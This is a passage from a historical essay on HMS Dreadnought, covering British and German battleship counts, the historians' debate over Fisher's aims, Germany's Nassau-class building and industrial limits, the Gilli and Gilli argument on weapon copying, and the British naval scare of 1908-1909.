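For 1909, one can sensibly count either the ships in service or, as ministers did, the ships expected in later years. In March, the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, put the number of pre-dreadnoughts at forty British and twenty German in a speech reproduced by Papers Past, and by the end of the year Britain also had the seven new ships. In July, McKenna said he expected Britain to have sixteen dreadnoughts and Germany thirteen on 1 April 1912, along with twenty-six and eighteen pre-dreadnoughts respectively that had been laid down in roughly the previous fifteen years (Hansard, 1909). That age limit matches the 1904 count. The last row of the table drops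 the limit and assumes that all the older ships of March 1909 are still in use in 1912.

| Count | New ships | Old ships | w = 1 | w = 0.3 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1904, built or building | 0 v 0 | 50 v 27 | 1.85 | 1.85 | undefined |
| Late 1909, in service | 7 v 0 | 40 v 20 | 2.35 | 3.17 | Germany has none |
| April 1912, as forecast | 16 v 13 | 26 v 18 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.23 |
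| April 1912, with all the old ships of 1909 | 16 v 13 | 40 v 20 | 1.70 | 1.47 | 1.23 |

By 1909 the dreadnought had increased Britain's lead, and the less the older ships were worth, the larger that lead was. Germany would have faced worse odds in a war that year than in 1904. The harm to Britain would come later, when the German ships then under construction were ready.

The forecast for 1912 shows a much smaller lead, but most of the fall from 1.85 does not depend on w. Even if an old ship had been worth as much as a new one, the lead would have dropped to 1.35. Britain had laid down most of its battleships in the 1890s, and they were reaching the age limit. Since then it had been building only slightly faster than Germany. Between 1900 and 1904, before work on *Dreadnought* began, Britain laid down thirteen battleships and Germany ten, a ratio of 1.3 (Hansard, 1905).

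McKenna's answers of May 1911 support the same conclusion. He counted completed battleships of at least 10,000 tons that had been launched no more than ten years earlier. Britain had thirty to Germany's ten in March 1904, and twenty-four to eighteen in March 1911. Britain's lead thus fell from a ratio of 3 to 1.33 on a count that treated dreadnoughts and older types alike.

Fisher's critics could object that the age limit hides the damage, since without the new type Britain would have kept using its older ships for longer. The last row therefore drops the age limit. In that row, the loss of value reduces Britain's lead from 1.70 to 1.47 if w is 0.3 and to 1.23 if w is 0. With the age limit, the lead falls by only 0.06 and 0.12 respectively.

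People at the time did not agree on a value for w. *Lord Nelson* could fire half as many heavy guns to one side as *Dreadnought*, which suggests 0.5. Its slower speed and the difficulty of correcting its fire at long range would lower the figure, but a fight at close quarters, where its 9.2-inch guns were useful, would raise it. McKenna told the Commons in March 1909 that the older ships were not yet obsolete but would have shorter lives. The Spectator (1909) reported his prediction that they would one day go to the scrap-heap and supremacy would depend entirely on dreadnoughts, which means w was falling towards 0.

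In July 1909 the MP Robert Harcourt asked whether pre-dreadnoughts would still have enough fighting value in March 1914 to make Britain safe with twenty-six dreadnoughts against twenty-one foreign ones. McKenna asked to be excused from answering a controversial question (Hansard, 1909).

The formula also understates Britain's lead by treating an old British ship and an old German ship as equals. By Asquith's figures, British pre-dreadnoughts averaged about 14,600 tons and German ones 12,050. If fighting value is proportional to tonnage, and w is 0.3 for a British ship, Britain's lead in the third row rises from 1.29 to about 1.36. Raw totals can mislead even more. The Colonist's *British and German Ship-Building* (1909) listed fifty-nine British battleships and thirty-four German for March 1908, but eight of the German ships were only 4,000 tons. Britain had thirty-nine ships over 13,000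 tons and Germany had three.

The forecast of sixteen British dreadnoughts also leaves out four that the government had not yet decided to order. With those four, the lead at w = 0 would be 1.54 instead of 1.23. To keep its 1904 lead of 1.85 in new ships alone, Britain would have needed twenty-four against Germany's thirteen. Britain still led after *Dreadnought*, but its older ships now gave it much less protection, so its safety depended much more on what it ordered next.

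### Whom the ship was meant for

If Fisher built *Dreadnought* to beat Germany, the risk of resetting Britain's lead seems to have been part of a naval race that had already begun, but if he had other enemies in mind, he may have started that race partly by accident. Marder thought Fisher was preparing for Germany. From the late 1970s, revisionist historians, most prominently Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, challenged this view. Ross sets out their arguments.

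Sumida begins with Britain's financial crisis in the early 1900s, which meant it could not go on building every kind of warship in the numbers it thought it needed. Selborne told his admirals to stop drawing up ideal plans and then looking for the funds, and instead to start from a gold sovereign and ask "How much can we squeeze out of it". Sumida also stresses Fisher's belief that a calculating device by the inventor Arthur Pollen would soon allow ships to hit at very long range. A fast ship with thin armour could then destroy an opponent before coming within range of its guns.

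In Lambert's account, Fisher meant to replace all three types of large ship that Britain used to defend its coast, its empire and its trade routes. Submarines and torpedo boats would make the waters around Britain too dangerous for an invader, and squadrons of battlecruisers would sail from home to wherever the empire or its trade was under threat. This would have been cheaper than keeping ships permanently on distant stations. The plan also suited a war with France better than one with Germany, since the French had built fast armoured cruisers to raid British shipping and the Germans had few.

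The revisionists rely heavily on Fisher's letters and private papers. In January 1904 he told Balfour that within a few years submarines would prevent any fleet from staying in the Mediterranean or the English Channel. In a paper of May 1904 he asked what use the existing kind of battleship was and answered "NONE!" Sumida and Lambert also cite his redistribution of the fleet, which allowed it to concentrate in the Mediterranean or the Channel and was not focused mainly on the North Sea. The 1905–06 budget also fits their case. It provided for only one battleship but four armoured cruisers, though the government later dropped one of the cruisers.

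Fisher was inconsistent about the value of battleships. His paper of May 1904 attacked them but also listed a 21-knot battleship among the four types of ship the navy needed. Selborne responded to the attack in the margin, writing that the Japanese, who were winning a war with their battleships, did not seem to agree.

Seligmann relies on what the Royal Navy knew and built. Its intelligence department wrote assessments of the danger from Germany from the start of the century, and it respected German engineering and training. Forts and defended harbours, a legacy of centuries of war with France, protected Britain's Channel coast. The North Sea coast had few, and much of it lay closer to German naval bases than to British ones. By August 1914 the navy had ordered thirty-two dreadnought battleships, and Seligmann points out that it stationed all of them facing Germany.

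In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, Seligmann also accuses the revisionists of dismissing inconvenient Admiralty papers as a smokescreen and of claiming that the documents that would prove their case were destroyed. Seligmann and Morgan-Owen, in *Evolution or Revolution?*, add that Fisher was manipulative and adapted his message to his audience. They see little point in basing the history of a large institution on plans he never carried out. In their view, the navy changed gradually and the battle fleet remained at the centre of its plans.

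Some of this evidence is too late to explain *Dreadnought*. The thirty-two battleships of 1914 reflect British policy in that year, which could have changed since 1905. Seligmann also asks what threat Russia could have posed after Japan destroyed its navy, but the design committee finished its work in February 1905, three months before the decisive battle at Tsushima. The building figures support him better. Between 1900 and 1904, Germany laid down ten battleships, while France and Russia laid down six each. But those figures leave out cruisers, which the revisionists think worried Fisher most.

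Ross thinks Fisher, who had contempt for battleships, built *Dreadnought* to demonstrate technology on the way to the battlecruiser. A turbine battleship would convince doubters more readily than a turbine cruiser, and neither the public nor the government was ready to hear that the age of the battleship was over. The choice was also practical because the navy's own designers had drawn up *Dreadnought*, so Fisher could build it at Portsmouth, a yard he knew well and could hurry. The design for *Invincible* had come from Armstrong-Whitworth, a private company that he had less control over. Ross infers much of this from circumstances, since Fisher rarely explained himself.

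If that was the plan, building *Dreadnought* so quickly spoiled it. The ship was finished two years before the first battlecruiser was ready for trials. Fisher had advertised it as the ship of the future, so he had no good reason to refuse more. In January 1906 a committee that he had filled with his own supporters concluded that Russia's defeat had weakened the case for large armoured cruisers. The committee saw Germany as the remaining threat, but Germany was building battleships, and *Dreadnought* was already a match for those. It recommended that every armoured ship in the coming year's programme be a battleship of the new type.

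The navy was now ordering ships with Germany in mind, whatever Fisher had wanted in 1904. The budget published that March allowed for four ships, but the government cut one in July, and members of both houses of Parliament protested loudly.

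## How Germany matched the new battleship, 1906–1912

German yards began no battleships in 1906. They had started their last pre-dreadnoughts the year before, and they laid the first keels of the new type in the summer of 1907, nearly a year and a half after Britain launched *Dreadnought*. Many yards needed the pause because their slips in 1905 were too narrow for so large a ship. Tirpitz also needed the time to settle the design and get the money.

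Germany's design work was further along than the gap suggests. *The Origins of German Seapower* (Weir, 1982) traces it in the files of the Imperial Naval Office. A 1904 design had heavy guns of two calibres on 14,000 tons, a 1905 design had eight guns of a single calibre on 17,000 tons, and by 1906 the design had twelve guns on 18,000 tons. Kaiser Wilhelm approved a twelve-gun version on 4 October 1905, two days after Portsmouth laid *Dreadnought*'s keel. His designers were trying to match the *Lord Nelson* class and whatever the British might build next. They did not get the idea from *Dreadnought*, though after it appeared Tirpitz could hardly save money by building a smaller ship.

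### The Nassau class

The four ships of the *Nassau* class each carried twelve 11-inch guns in six turrets: one at the bow, one at the stern and two along each side. The turrets on the far side could not fire across the ship, so only eight guns could aim at the same target. *Dreadnought* could also fire eight guns to one side but carried only ten, a significant saving in weight according to History of War's *Nassau class battleships*. The German designers saw some value in a reserve of guns on the sheltered side. But *Nassau Class Dreadnought Battleship* explains that the layout was mainly a result of keeping piston engines, which filled so much of the hull that there was no room to store ammunition for more turrets along the centreline.

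Weir found that the German naval office at first rejected a 12-inch gun because it considered Krupp's newest 11-inch model equally effective, lighter and cheaper. *Nassau*'s 11-inch shell weighed 666 pounds and *Dreadnought*'s 12-inch shell 850, so the German broadside was about a fifth lighter. According to History of War, the better quality of German armour-piercing shells largely made up for the difference.

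The chief designer, Hans Bürkner, cared more about protection than speed or guns, according to Osprey Publishing's *German Super Battleships*, and later German dreadnoughts were designed with the same priority. The *Nassau* class had a 12-inch armour belt, an inch thicker than *Dreadnought*'s. The navy designed the ships for 19 knots, and on trial they made just over 20, about a knot slower than *Dreadnought*.

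The table gives dates and costs for three of the four ships. The figures for *Westfalen* and *Rheinland* come from *Nassau Class Dreadnought Battleship*. The cost of *Nassau* comes from the ship history *Nassau*, and its completion date comes from Weapons and Warfare.

| | *Nassau* | *Westfalen* | *Rheinland* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | Imperial yard, Wilhelmshaven | Weser, Bremen | Vulcan, Stettin |
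| Laid down | July 1907 | August 1907 | June 1907 |
| Completed | October 1909 | May 1910 | September 1910 |
| Building time | 26 months | 33 months | 39 months |
| Cost in marks | 37.4 million | 37.6 million | 36.9 million |

*Nassau*'s time is not quite comparable with the others. The navy took the ship over in October 1909 for trials that lasted into the following spring, so a newspaper count late that year could still show no finished German dreadnoughts. The yard had also lost time when a dockhand removed a plate by mistake and workers had to pump the ship out.

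The three ships cost an average of £1.83 million each, at the exchange rate then of about 20.4 marks to the pound. The Admiralty quoted £1.68 million for *Dreadnought*. Germany therefore seems to have paid more for a slightly slower ship with smaller guns, unless White was right that the British figure was far too low.

Work on the next four ships, the *Helgoland* class, began in 1908. They had 12-inch guns and better underwater protection, but the same piston engines and the same awkward turrets. All eight ships were in service by 1912.

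### Slips, docks and the Kiel Canal

A *Nassau* was 27 metres wide. The six main private shipyards hurriedly rebuilt their slips, and Weir reports that by early 1906 even the smallest of them, Weser, could take a ship 30 metres wide, while Vulcan could take one 41 metres wide. Of the navy's three yards, only Wilhelmshaven was large enough, so Tirpitz depended on private companies for most of his new battleships.

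Enlarging the Kiel Canal took much longer. The canal let German warships pass between the Baltic and the North Sea without going round Denmark, but its locks were too small for any dreadnought. The Reichstag voted money in 1906 to widen the canal and enlarge the docks. Work on the canal began in 1907 and ended in June 1914, a few weeks before the war.

Fisher's admirers later exaggerated how much this delay harmed Germany. The first German dreadnoughts joined the fleet in 1910 and could operate in the North Sea from Wilhelmshaven. But until 1914 Germany could not move them quickly between the North Sea and the Baltic, which would have mattered most in a war against both Britain and Russia.

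### Four capital ships a year

Tirpitz had planned to ask the Reichstag in 1906 for six more battleships and six large cruisers. The new type of battleship was so expensive that he dropped the battleships from the request. The amendment of June 1906 added the six cruisers, five for service overseas and one for the reserve. The navy soon began building its large cruisers as battlecruisers.

The navy laws fixed the number of ships but not their size, which helped Tirpitz a great deal. The laws counted several coast-defence vessels of about 4,000 tons as battleships. When one of these reached its age limit, the navy could replace it with a dreadnought four or five times as large without asking for more ships.

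The amendment of April 1908 cut a battleship's legal life from twenty-five years to twenty, so old ships were replaced sooner. A ship whose first payment dated from 1889, for example, was now due for replacement in 1909 instead of 1914. In the long run, this came to almost exactly the three capital ships a year that Tirpitz wanted. But at first it made an unusual number of old ships due for replacement within a few years, so the navy ordered four capital ships a year from 1908 to 1911, three of them battleships and one a large cruiser. Because this used up replacements early, the rate would drop to two in 1912 unless Tirpitz got another amendment.

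The two amendments committed the Reichstag to ships but created no new tax. They left the government to find the money, which Tirpitz regarded as its job. Weir puts the price of a battleship at 24 million marks in 1905 and 47 million by the debate of 1908, a rise of 96 per cent, while general wholesale prices rose by only 20 to 25 per cent. The rest of the increase came from larger ships, higher production costs and suppliers' profits. A year's programme of three battleships at 47 million marks each and one battlecruiser at 36.5 million, the price of the first battlecruiser, came to about 178 million marks.

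Tirpitz lobbied hard for these sums. He named Britain as the main adversary and warned the deputies that Germany could escape the danger of a British surprise attack only by building faster. During the debate on the 1908 bill, he gave wavering deputies tours of naval bases and new ships. The budget committee also visited the Schichau yard in Danzig, though its members went to find out for themselves why ships had become so expensive.

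### Mountings, armour and inspectors

Seligmann explains in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that a dreadnought's heavy guns and their mountings, the revolving machinery that carries and aims them, took longer to make than its hull. In Germany both came mainly from Krupp's works at Essen. Krupp spent more than 28 million marks enlarging the works between 1903 and 1908, adding an average of 5.2 acres a year. British visitors noticed the expansion, and the Admiralty began to wonder how fast Germany could now build battleships.

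Krupp was also one of only two German companies that could make the best armour in the quantities the navy needed, and it worked with the other, Dillinger, as a monopoly. They often delivered late. In 1905 optimists in the naval office hoped to cut building times to about 24 months, but according to Weir, Krupp still wanted six to eight months for guns and armour, which pushed the realistic figure to between 27 and 32 months. Schichau's director told two deputies that he could finish a capital ship in 22 months if Krupp met its deadlines. He had an interest in blaming a supplier, but the navy's construction department made the same complaint.

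The navy also caused delays, because it tested every product before accepting it and had too few inspectors. The Bismarckhütte steelworks once waited nearly three months for tests on its steel. One official at the Wilhelmshaven yard pointed out that the Prussian railways alone had ninety-six inspectors and asked why the navy could not afford more, but Tirpitz would not take the money from shipbuilding.

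In March 1909 Tirpitz told the Reichstag that a capital ship took an average of 36 months to build in a private yard and 40 in an imperial one, not counting trials. Build times varied widely, and *Nassau* took only 26 months in an imperial yard. Tirpitz also had some reason to play down German speed that month, because the British were already alarmed. But Wilhelm complained privately about the same figures. When he visited the Weser yard in March 1910, he found that the ship he had seen there a year earlier was still unlaunched, and wrote that it should have taken nine months.

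Tirpitz had more success with the price of armour. In 1905 Krupp cut its price from 1,900 marks a ton to 1,780, and by early 1909 the two companies were asking 1,550. Weir gives most of the credit to an American firm, Midvale, which sold armour more cheaply and was entering the European market. Tirpitz asked Midvale for samples and encouraged the German steelmaker Thyssen to compete, but Thyssen wanted a guarantee of at least a third of the navy's armour orders for ten years. The naval office also considered a state factory, but its construction chief thought it would need up to ten years to compete with Krupp. In the end the navy signed a long contract with the same two companies, so it paid less but still depended on them for delivery.

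### The turbine ships

Germany was slowest to adopt the turbine. In 1905 Tirpitz's office held that "the use of turbines in heavy warships does not recommend itself", as quoted in *Nassau*. Trials gave this view some support. The navy had fitted turbines to a light cruiser, the *Lübeck*, but its sister ship *Hamburg*, which had piston engines, accelerated and stopped more quickly in identical tests.

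Parsons, a British company with a German branch, was the main supplier of turbines. It offered the imperial yards a fifteen-year licence to build its turbines for 300,000 marks, less than one per cent of the cost of a *Nassau*. The head of the construction department, Admiral von Eickstedt, refused because he did not want to tie the navy to one design and suspected Parsons of keeping its best work for the British. Meanwhile, German companies looked for alternatives. The electrical firm AEG bought rights to an American turbine, the Curtis, and Krupp joined a group developing the Zoelly system.

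The battlecruiser *Von der Tann*, begun in 1908, was the first large German warship with turbines, which came from Parsons. The first German battleships with turbines were the five ships of the *Kaiser* class, begun from 1909 onward and finished in 1912 and 1913. One of them, *Friedrich der Grosse*, had AEG-Curtis turbines, but Weir finds that Parsons supplied most of the turbines in Germany's pre-war capital ships. He blames Tirpitz for leaving research to private firms that began late and pursued too many designs.

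### What Germany could copy

*Jane's* had published the idea of an all-big-gun ship in 1903, so Germany did not need to steal it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that German intelligence sent reports on *Dreadnought* itself, but that the navy systematically ignored them and German yards went on developing obsolete designs until late 1905. The yards were still starting pre-dreadnoughts that year, but the naval office had already drawn up an eight-gun design of the new type. Spying therefore seems to have added very little.

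Germany could buy some of what it lacked. Besides Parsons turbines, the navy acquired a rangefinder from a leading British manufacturer to test against its own new equipment, and the two performed about equally well. Britain also used German technology. Its steelmakers had been making armour with Krupp's hardening process under licence since the 1890s.

Germany built most of the new ship, though, with skills its industry already had. Krupp could make heavier guns and thicker armour plate because it had been making both for decades. The optical company Zeiss and the electrical firm Siemens worked with the navy on instruments. A country without such companies would have gained little from a full set of *Dreadnought*'s plans.

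Britain's building speed was much harder to copy, because a set of drawings could not fix the problems that slowed French and German building. France did not lack technical knowledge, but it was even slower than Germany and, according to Weir, took 50 to 60 months to build a capital ship. Admiral Rollmann, Eickstedt's successor, blamed this on lack of money, complicated designs, a shortage of staff and slow subcontractors, and he had most of the same problems himself.

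### Why copying became harder

Gilli and Gilli use the German case to argue that copying weapons was once easy and no longer is. Imitation saves a country time and money only if it can quickly build up the factories, laboratories and skilled workforce the weapon requires, and the inventor's know-how spreads. They argue that modern weapons are now too complex for either condition to hold.

A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, and one of the 2010s has about 300,000. If any two parts might interfere, n parts have n(n − 1)/2 possible conflicts, which is about 45,000 for 300 parts and about 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find out which ones do, largely by building and testing.

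Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Gilli and Gilli give the example of Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear warheads. The United States produced it in the 1980s, but when it later tried to make more, the effort took ten years and cost more than 90 million dollars, because there were few records and almost everyone who knew the process had left. So even the original maker may be unable to reproduce its product from documents.

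They find that Germany copied *Dreadnought* within three to five years, although it had little experience of building modern battleships and Tirpitz had held back work on turbines. Their account of the engineering is not always reliable. They write that *Dreadnought* used turbines instead of boilers, but a turbine needs boilers to make its steam. They also say that German companies without foreign partners were making excellent turbines by 1910 or 1911, which is hard to reconcile with Weir's evidence that the navy mostly bought from Parsons.

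The figure of three to five years depends on what counts as a copy. *Dreadnought* was finished in December 1906. Germany had an all-big-gun battleship less than three years later, if *Nassau* counts as finished when it was delivered for trials, but had none with turbines until 1912.

A modern comparison is China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers obtained about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and China recovered the wreck of an F-117, an earlier stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. China began work on its own fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017. It saved almost no time, since the United States had taken about twenty years to develop the F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 still inferior in 2017, with features that made it easier to detect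 on radar and engines too weak to push it past the speed of sound without burning extra fuel. China spent about 22 billion dollars on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and one of the engines intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test.

Since then, China has put the J-20 into large-scale production and replaced its Russian engines with Chinese ones. In 2023 it began flying the aircraft with the WS-15, the more powerful engine it had always intended to use. By the middle of the decade, outside estimates put the fleet at well over 200, more than the number of F-22s the United States built. It is still hard to judge from outside how the two aircraft would compare in combat. But complexity delayed China for a long time without stopping it, and the pessimism about Chinese engines in 2019 now looks mistaken.

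The political scientist Robert Farley objected to the choice of *Dreadnought* as a parallel for stealth in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He argued that the ship mostly rearranged existing technologies, while stealth required research at the frontier. Britain was also not the first country to think of the design. He suggested precision-guided weapons as a better modern parallel to the ship, since they also combine existing parts and China has mastered them more easily than stealth.

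Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*. They agreed that some innovations are harder to copy than others, but said that their theory was about change over 150 years and that *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day. They added that some of the ship's parts were quite new, since turbines had reached warships only in the late 1890s and the British were still choosing between fire-control systems in 1913. The F-22 also improved on earlier aircraft, including the F-117.

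Germany's record gives Farley some support. It quickly put familiar guns and armour into a new arrangement, but took longest to adopt the turbine, the least familiar part. A fairer test of the theory would therefore compare engines. Germany had a turbine battleship less than six years after *Dreadnought* was finished, while China first flew the J-20 with its intended engine about eighteen years after the F-22 entered service. China still took about three times as long, but some of that difference has nothing to do with complexity, because Parsons was willing to sell Germany its turbines, while no American company could have sold China the F-22's engine.

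## The British naval scare of 1908–1909

On 16 March 1909 McKenna told the House of Commons that the government had thought it knew how fast Germany was building, but did not. The Admiralty had learned that German yards were gathering material for battleships they were not supposed to begin until April. It concluded that Germany might equal or pass Britain in dreadnoughts within three years, and the news set off a public panic. Germany came nowhere near drawing level. Seligmann re-examined the intelligence behind the scare and found most of it accurate, so the mistake lay in the Admiralty's interpretation.

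### What British visitors saw

Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, and the navy had only £500 a year for secret work. The navy relied on German newspapers, Reichstag debates and its naval attaché in Berlin, who toured the shipyards openly. In September 1905 the attaché, Captain Reginald Allenby, estimated that Germany's four best private yards could start five battleships at once and deliver ten within five years. A month later Britain laid *Dreadnought*'s keel at Portsmouth, and many of the slips Allenby had counted were too small for such a ship.

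His successor, Commander Philip Dumas, toured the yards again in the summer of 1906. He reported that Germany could build nine battleships of the largest size and three large armoured cruisers in two years and nine months. If speed mattered more than numbers, six yards could each finish an 18,000-ton battleship in two years.

These figures caused little alarm in London, because guns and mountings took longer to make than hulls. The Admiralty therefore watched Krupp, which often let foreign officers visit its works at Essen. Allenby's report of his 1905 visit is lost, and his diary has little about guns. Dumas went in 1906 and again in 1907, when he learned that Krupp was building two workshops of 22,000 square metres each for German orders alone.

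The most famous informant was H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, a British arms firm that stood to profit if Britain built more ships. In May 1906 he warned the Admiralty that Krupp was installing machinery that made sense only if it meant to produce many more heavy guns and mountings. Captain Henry Jackson, who was in charge of the navy's shipbuilding, noted that "a confirmation of this intelligence from an unprejudiced source is desirable". The Admiralty had known about the expansion at Krupp's Essen works since 1905. Mulliner became famous through the letters he sent the newspapers in 1909, complaining that the Admiralty had treated him badly.

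In July 1908 Captain Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, put the reports together and thought that once Krupp's new plant was working, Germany could double its output and lay down eight or nine battleships a year, finishing each in two and a half to three years. Two months earlier the Admiralty had estimated Britain's own maximum at six a year, each delivered two years after it was ordered. On these figures Germany could start more ships each year, though Britain would finish each one sooner.

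### Two contracts promised early

Slade's estimate worried few people while Germany kept to its published timetable, but in late July 1908 a rumour went round Berlin that Germany would start ships early. Dumas, who was about to leave his post, saw Fisher in London on 4 August. He later maintained that he had told the Admiralty about the early ships and explained that the yards wanted to keep their men in work during a slump. Such memories are suspect, but ten days after the meeting Fisher wrote to McKenna that the Germans were reportedly about to start one more ship than planned because their dockyards were short of work. The Admiralty therefore seems to have heard the harmless explanation first.

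On 13 October the *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that the navy had already assigned two battleships of the 1909 programme. The new attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story. Over the winter he also reported that builders were collecting material and that the navy could apparently carry unspent money over to the next year, so it did not have to wait for the Reichstag. The Schichau yard in Danzig kept refusing to let him in.

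The Admiralty wanted a second source and turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who managed artillery and shipbuilding at the arms company Vickers. He left for Germany in late February 1909. In Hamburg, the Blohm & Voss yard showed him its merchant side, from which he could see that it had not laid down any extra warships, though its plating shop looked busier than its known orders required. The Schichau yard turned him away, so he walked out onto the rough ice in front of it to look. He saw that a small cruiser had left its slip early and that men were building the keel of a large battleship in its place, a month before the yard was due to receive the contract.

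Other reports pointed the same way. An Argentine commission that had toured German yards as a prospective buyer told the Admiralty that at least twelve battleships were under construction and that about a hundred large naval guns were nearly finished at Essen. In Constantinople, a representative of Erhardt, another German arms firm, told a British officer that Krupp was secretly preparing parts for a fleet to equal England's. The Argentine report was probably more reliable, because the commission had visited Essen and the Erhardt representative was passing on gossip about a competitor.

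### Thirteen, seventeen or twenty-one

Germany had ordered five dreadnoughts before the financial year 1908–09 and four during it. The four of 1909–10 would bring the total to thirteen, and the four of 1910–11 to seventeen. Parliament accepted these numbers but argued about how many of the ships would be ready by April 1912, when the ships Britain was about to order would be ready. In the debate of 16 March, recorded in Hansard, ministers and the leader of the opposition, Arthur Balfour, worked through several possibilities.

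| What Germany might do | German dreadnoughts, April 1912 | British dreadnoughts, April 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the ships of 1909–10 and earlier | 13 | 16 |
| Also speed up the ships of 1910–11 | 17 | 20, with four extra ships |
| Lay down eight ships in 1909, as Balfour believed it had in 1908 | 21 | 20 |
| Lay down a further four in April 1910 | 25 | 20 |

Seligmann gives the British total as eighteen. That is probably the twelve ships Britain had already built or ordered plus the six the Admiralty first asked for that winter. Asquith told the House that seventeen German ships were possible and thirteen certain. The Spectator complained that week that the government's figures were too confused and tentative to go into. Germany had ten ships in the spring of 1912 and did not reach twenty-one until after the war had begun.

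Most of the disagreement was about building time. A year earlier Asquith had said that a dreadnought took thirty months to build in Germany and twenty-four in Britain. He now told the House that Britain had lost this advantage. McKenna counted fourteen German slips that could take a dreadnought, up from hardly any two years before, with three more under construction. Balfour insisted on assuming a two-year building time for both countries, which would put Germany ahead by thirteen dreadnoughts to ten in December 1910.

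Germany's lead depended heavily on how long its ships took to build. Slade had written in October that ships begun early would have a start of about fourteen months over the British ships of the same year. If both countries took twenty-four months to build a ship, the German ships would be ready fourteen months sooner. If the Germans took thirty-six months and the British still took twenty-four, the German lead would fall to two months, and if the Germans took forty, the British ships would be ready first. By Balfour's account, recent British ships had taken at least twenty-seven months, which moves each result at least three months in Germany's favour. Even with that correction, the forecast of seventeen German ships does not hold.

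### How accurate reports produced a false forecast

At the end of March Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that in the autumn of 1908 he had promised contracts for two ships of the coming year's programme, the battleship *Oldenburg* to Schichau and the battlecruiser *Goeben* to Blohm & Voss. He said he had wanted a better price, and that the yards would receive no money until the Reichstag voted it. If Schichau had started early to avoid dismissing workmen, he said, that was the yard's own decision. He still expected both ships thirty-six months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909.

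Tirpitz had a motive to make the affair sound routine, but neither ship entered service early, which supports his account. His description of the workmen also matched what Dumas said he had reported in August. On paper, nothing unusual had happened, because the official German order date for both ships was 8 April 1909, as McKenna told Parliament the following year (Hansard, 1910).

The Admiralty's reports were about slips, cranes and workshops, which a visitor could see and which were as good as the visitors thought. Seligmann found little sign in the surviving papers that it knew how late Krupp and Dillinger delivered armour, or how often the German navy held up its own ships with design changes and slow inspections. A battleship needs its hull, guns, armour and inspections, so yearly output can be no higher than the slowest of these allows:

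output = min(hulls, guns and mountings, armour, inspections)

New slips and gun shops raised the first two terms. They could not raise output while armour and inspections were holding the ships back.

Slow building also makes a country seem to be building faster than it is. If it starts four ships a year, a visitor will find eight in the yards when each takes two years to build, and twelve when each takes three. This makes the Argentine reports seem less alarming. Germany had openly ordered nine dreadnoughts by then, and adding the ships begun early brings the total close to the twelve the Argentines counted. At twelve guns per battleship, a hundred guns would arm about eight ships, though some of the nine may already have had theirs.

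The Admiralty assumed the worst about almost everything it heard. Seligmann considers paranoia unlikely in such hard-headed men and thinks they were being prudent. Tirpitz had done what he had always denied doing, so the Admiralty no longer trusted him about delivery dates. Fisher wrote to the king's assistant private secretary that "we must have a large margin against lying!"

Rumours spread after that. In June the Ashburton Guardian's *Contracts for Battleships* (1909) repeated a report from Berlin and Kiel that Germany had signed the contracts for the year's other two ships, though Tirpitz had said these would wait until after the summer. The Admiralty later told Parliament that it expected Germany to place them on 1 October and had no further evidence of acceleration, according to Hansard's *german shipbuilding programme*.

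### Capability and intention

The German government had assured Britain that it would not speed up its programme. In the debate of 29 March, recorded in Hansard, Grey said the Germans had told him that they would not have thirteen dreadnoughts until the end of 1912, and that the two ships promised early would not be ready for service before October of that year. He accepted this in good faith, but pointed out that Germany still had the power to accelerate. Krupp could stockpile gun mountings without breaking any assurance, and the German government might change its mind if European politics changed. Ten more ships would be under construction by the end of 1912, and Germany might then finish them very quickly.

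Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote in a minute of March 1910 that the important point about the Germans was "what they can do when the need arises", not what they said they had done or meant to do.

In *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany*, Crowe (1907) had already argued in general terms that Britain did not need to decide whether Germany was deliberately seeking mastery of Europe and the seas or was a vigorous country extending its trade and influence without any settled plan. He thought unplanned growth could turn into a design at any stage, and that a Germany supreme on land and sea would be equally dangerous in either case.

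Crowe still devoted much of the memorandum to Germany's intentions. He traced a Prussian policy of deliberate conquest back to Frederick the Great, and he read the Moroccan crisis of 1905 as an attempt to break up the Entente by frightening France. But according to an essay on the memorandum at Classics of Strategy, he saw little reason to fear that the tensions would end in armed conflict.

The case for judging a rival by its capability is strongest when weapons take a long time to build, because a government can change its policy in a week, but a battleship ordered in reply will not be ready for two years. How much this matters depends on how quickly the rival can turn its capacity into ships. If Germany needed thirty-six months to build a battleship and Britain twenty-four, Britain could have ordered one a year after Germany did and finished it at the same time. Britain had heard of the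 early German contracts within weeks. The principle was reasonable, but the Admiralty applied it with the wrong building time.

Arming against a rival's capabilities also has no obvious stopping point. Balfour's twenty-five ships were a capability too, and a country that arms against everything its rival could conceivably do will never have enough. Germans could reason in the same way, since the British fleet was able to attack Kiel in 1909, whatever ministers intended. Yet Grey dismissed German fears of an attack as wild, in effect asking Germany to trust British intentions, in the same speech in which he explained why Britain could not rely on Germany's.

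Grey's practical answer was better than the general argument. He told the House that Britain could build far more hulls than Germany and was probably ahead in heavy guns as well. Only gun mountings were in doubt, and the Admiralty had arranged for manufacturers to enlarge their plant within months. Once they had, Britain could wait to order a large batch of ships and still get them quickly. This would protect it if Germany changed its mind, without committing it to eight ships of a design that might soon be out of date.

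### "Contractors' gossip"

David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, called the evidence "contractors' gossip" and "false information to frighten us". Several historians have shared his doubts. Nicholas Lambert, whose account of Fisher's plans generally plays down the German danger, has written that the Admiralty exploited public fears to get money.

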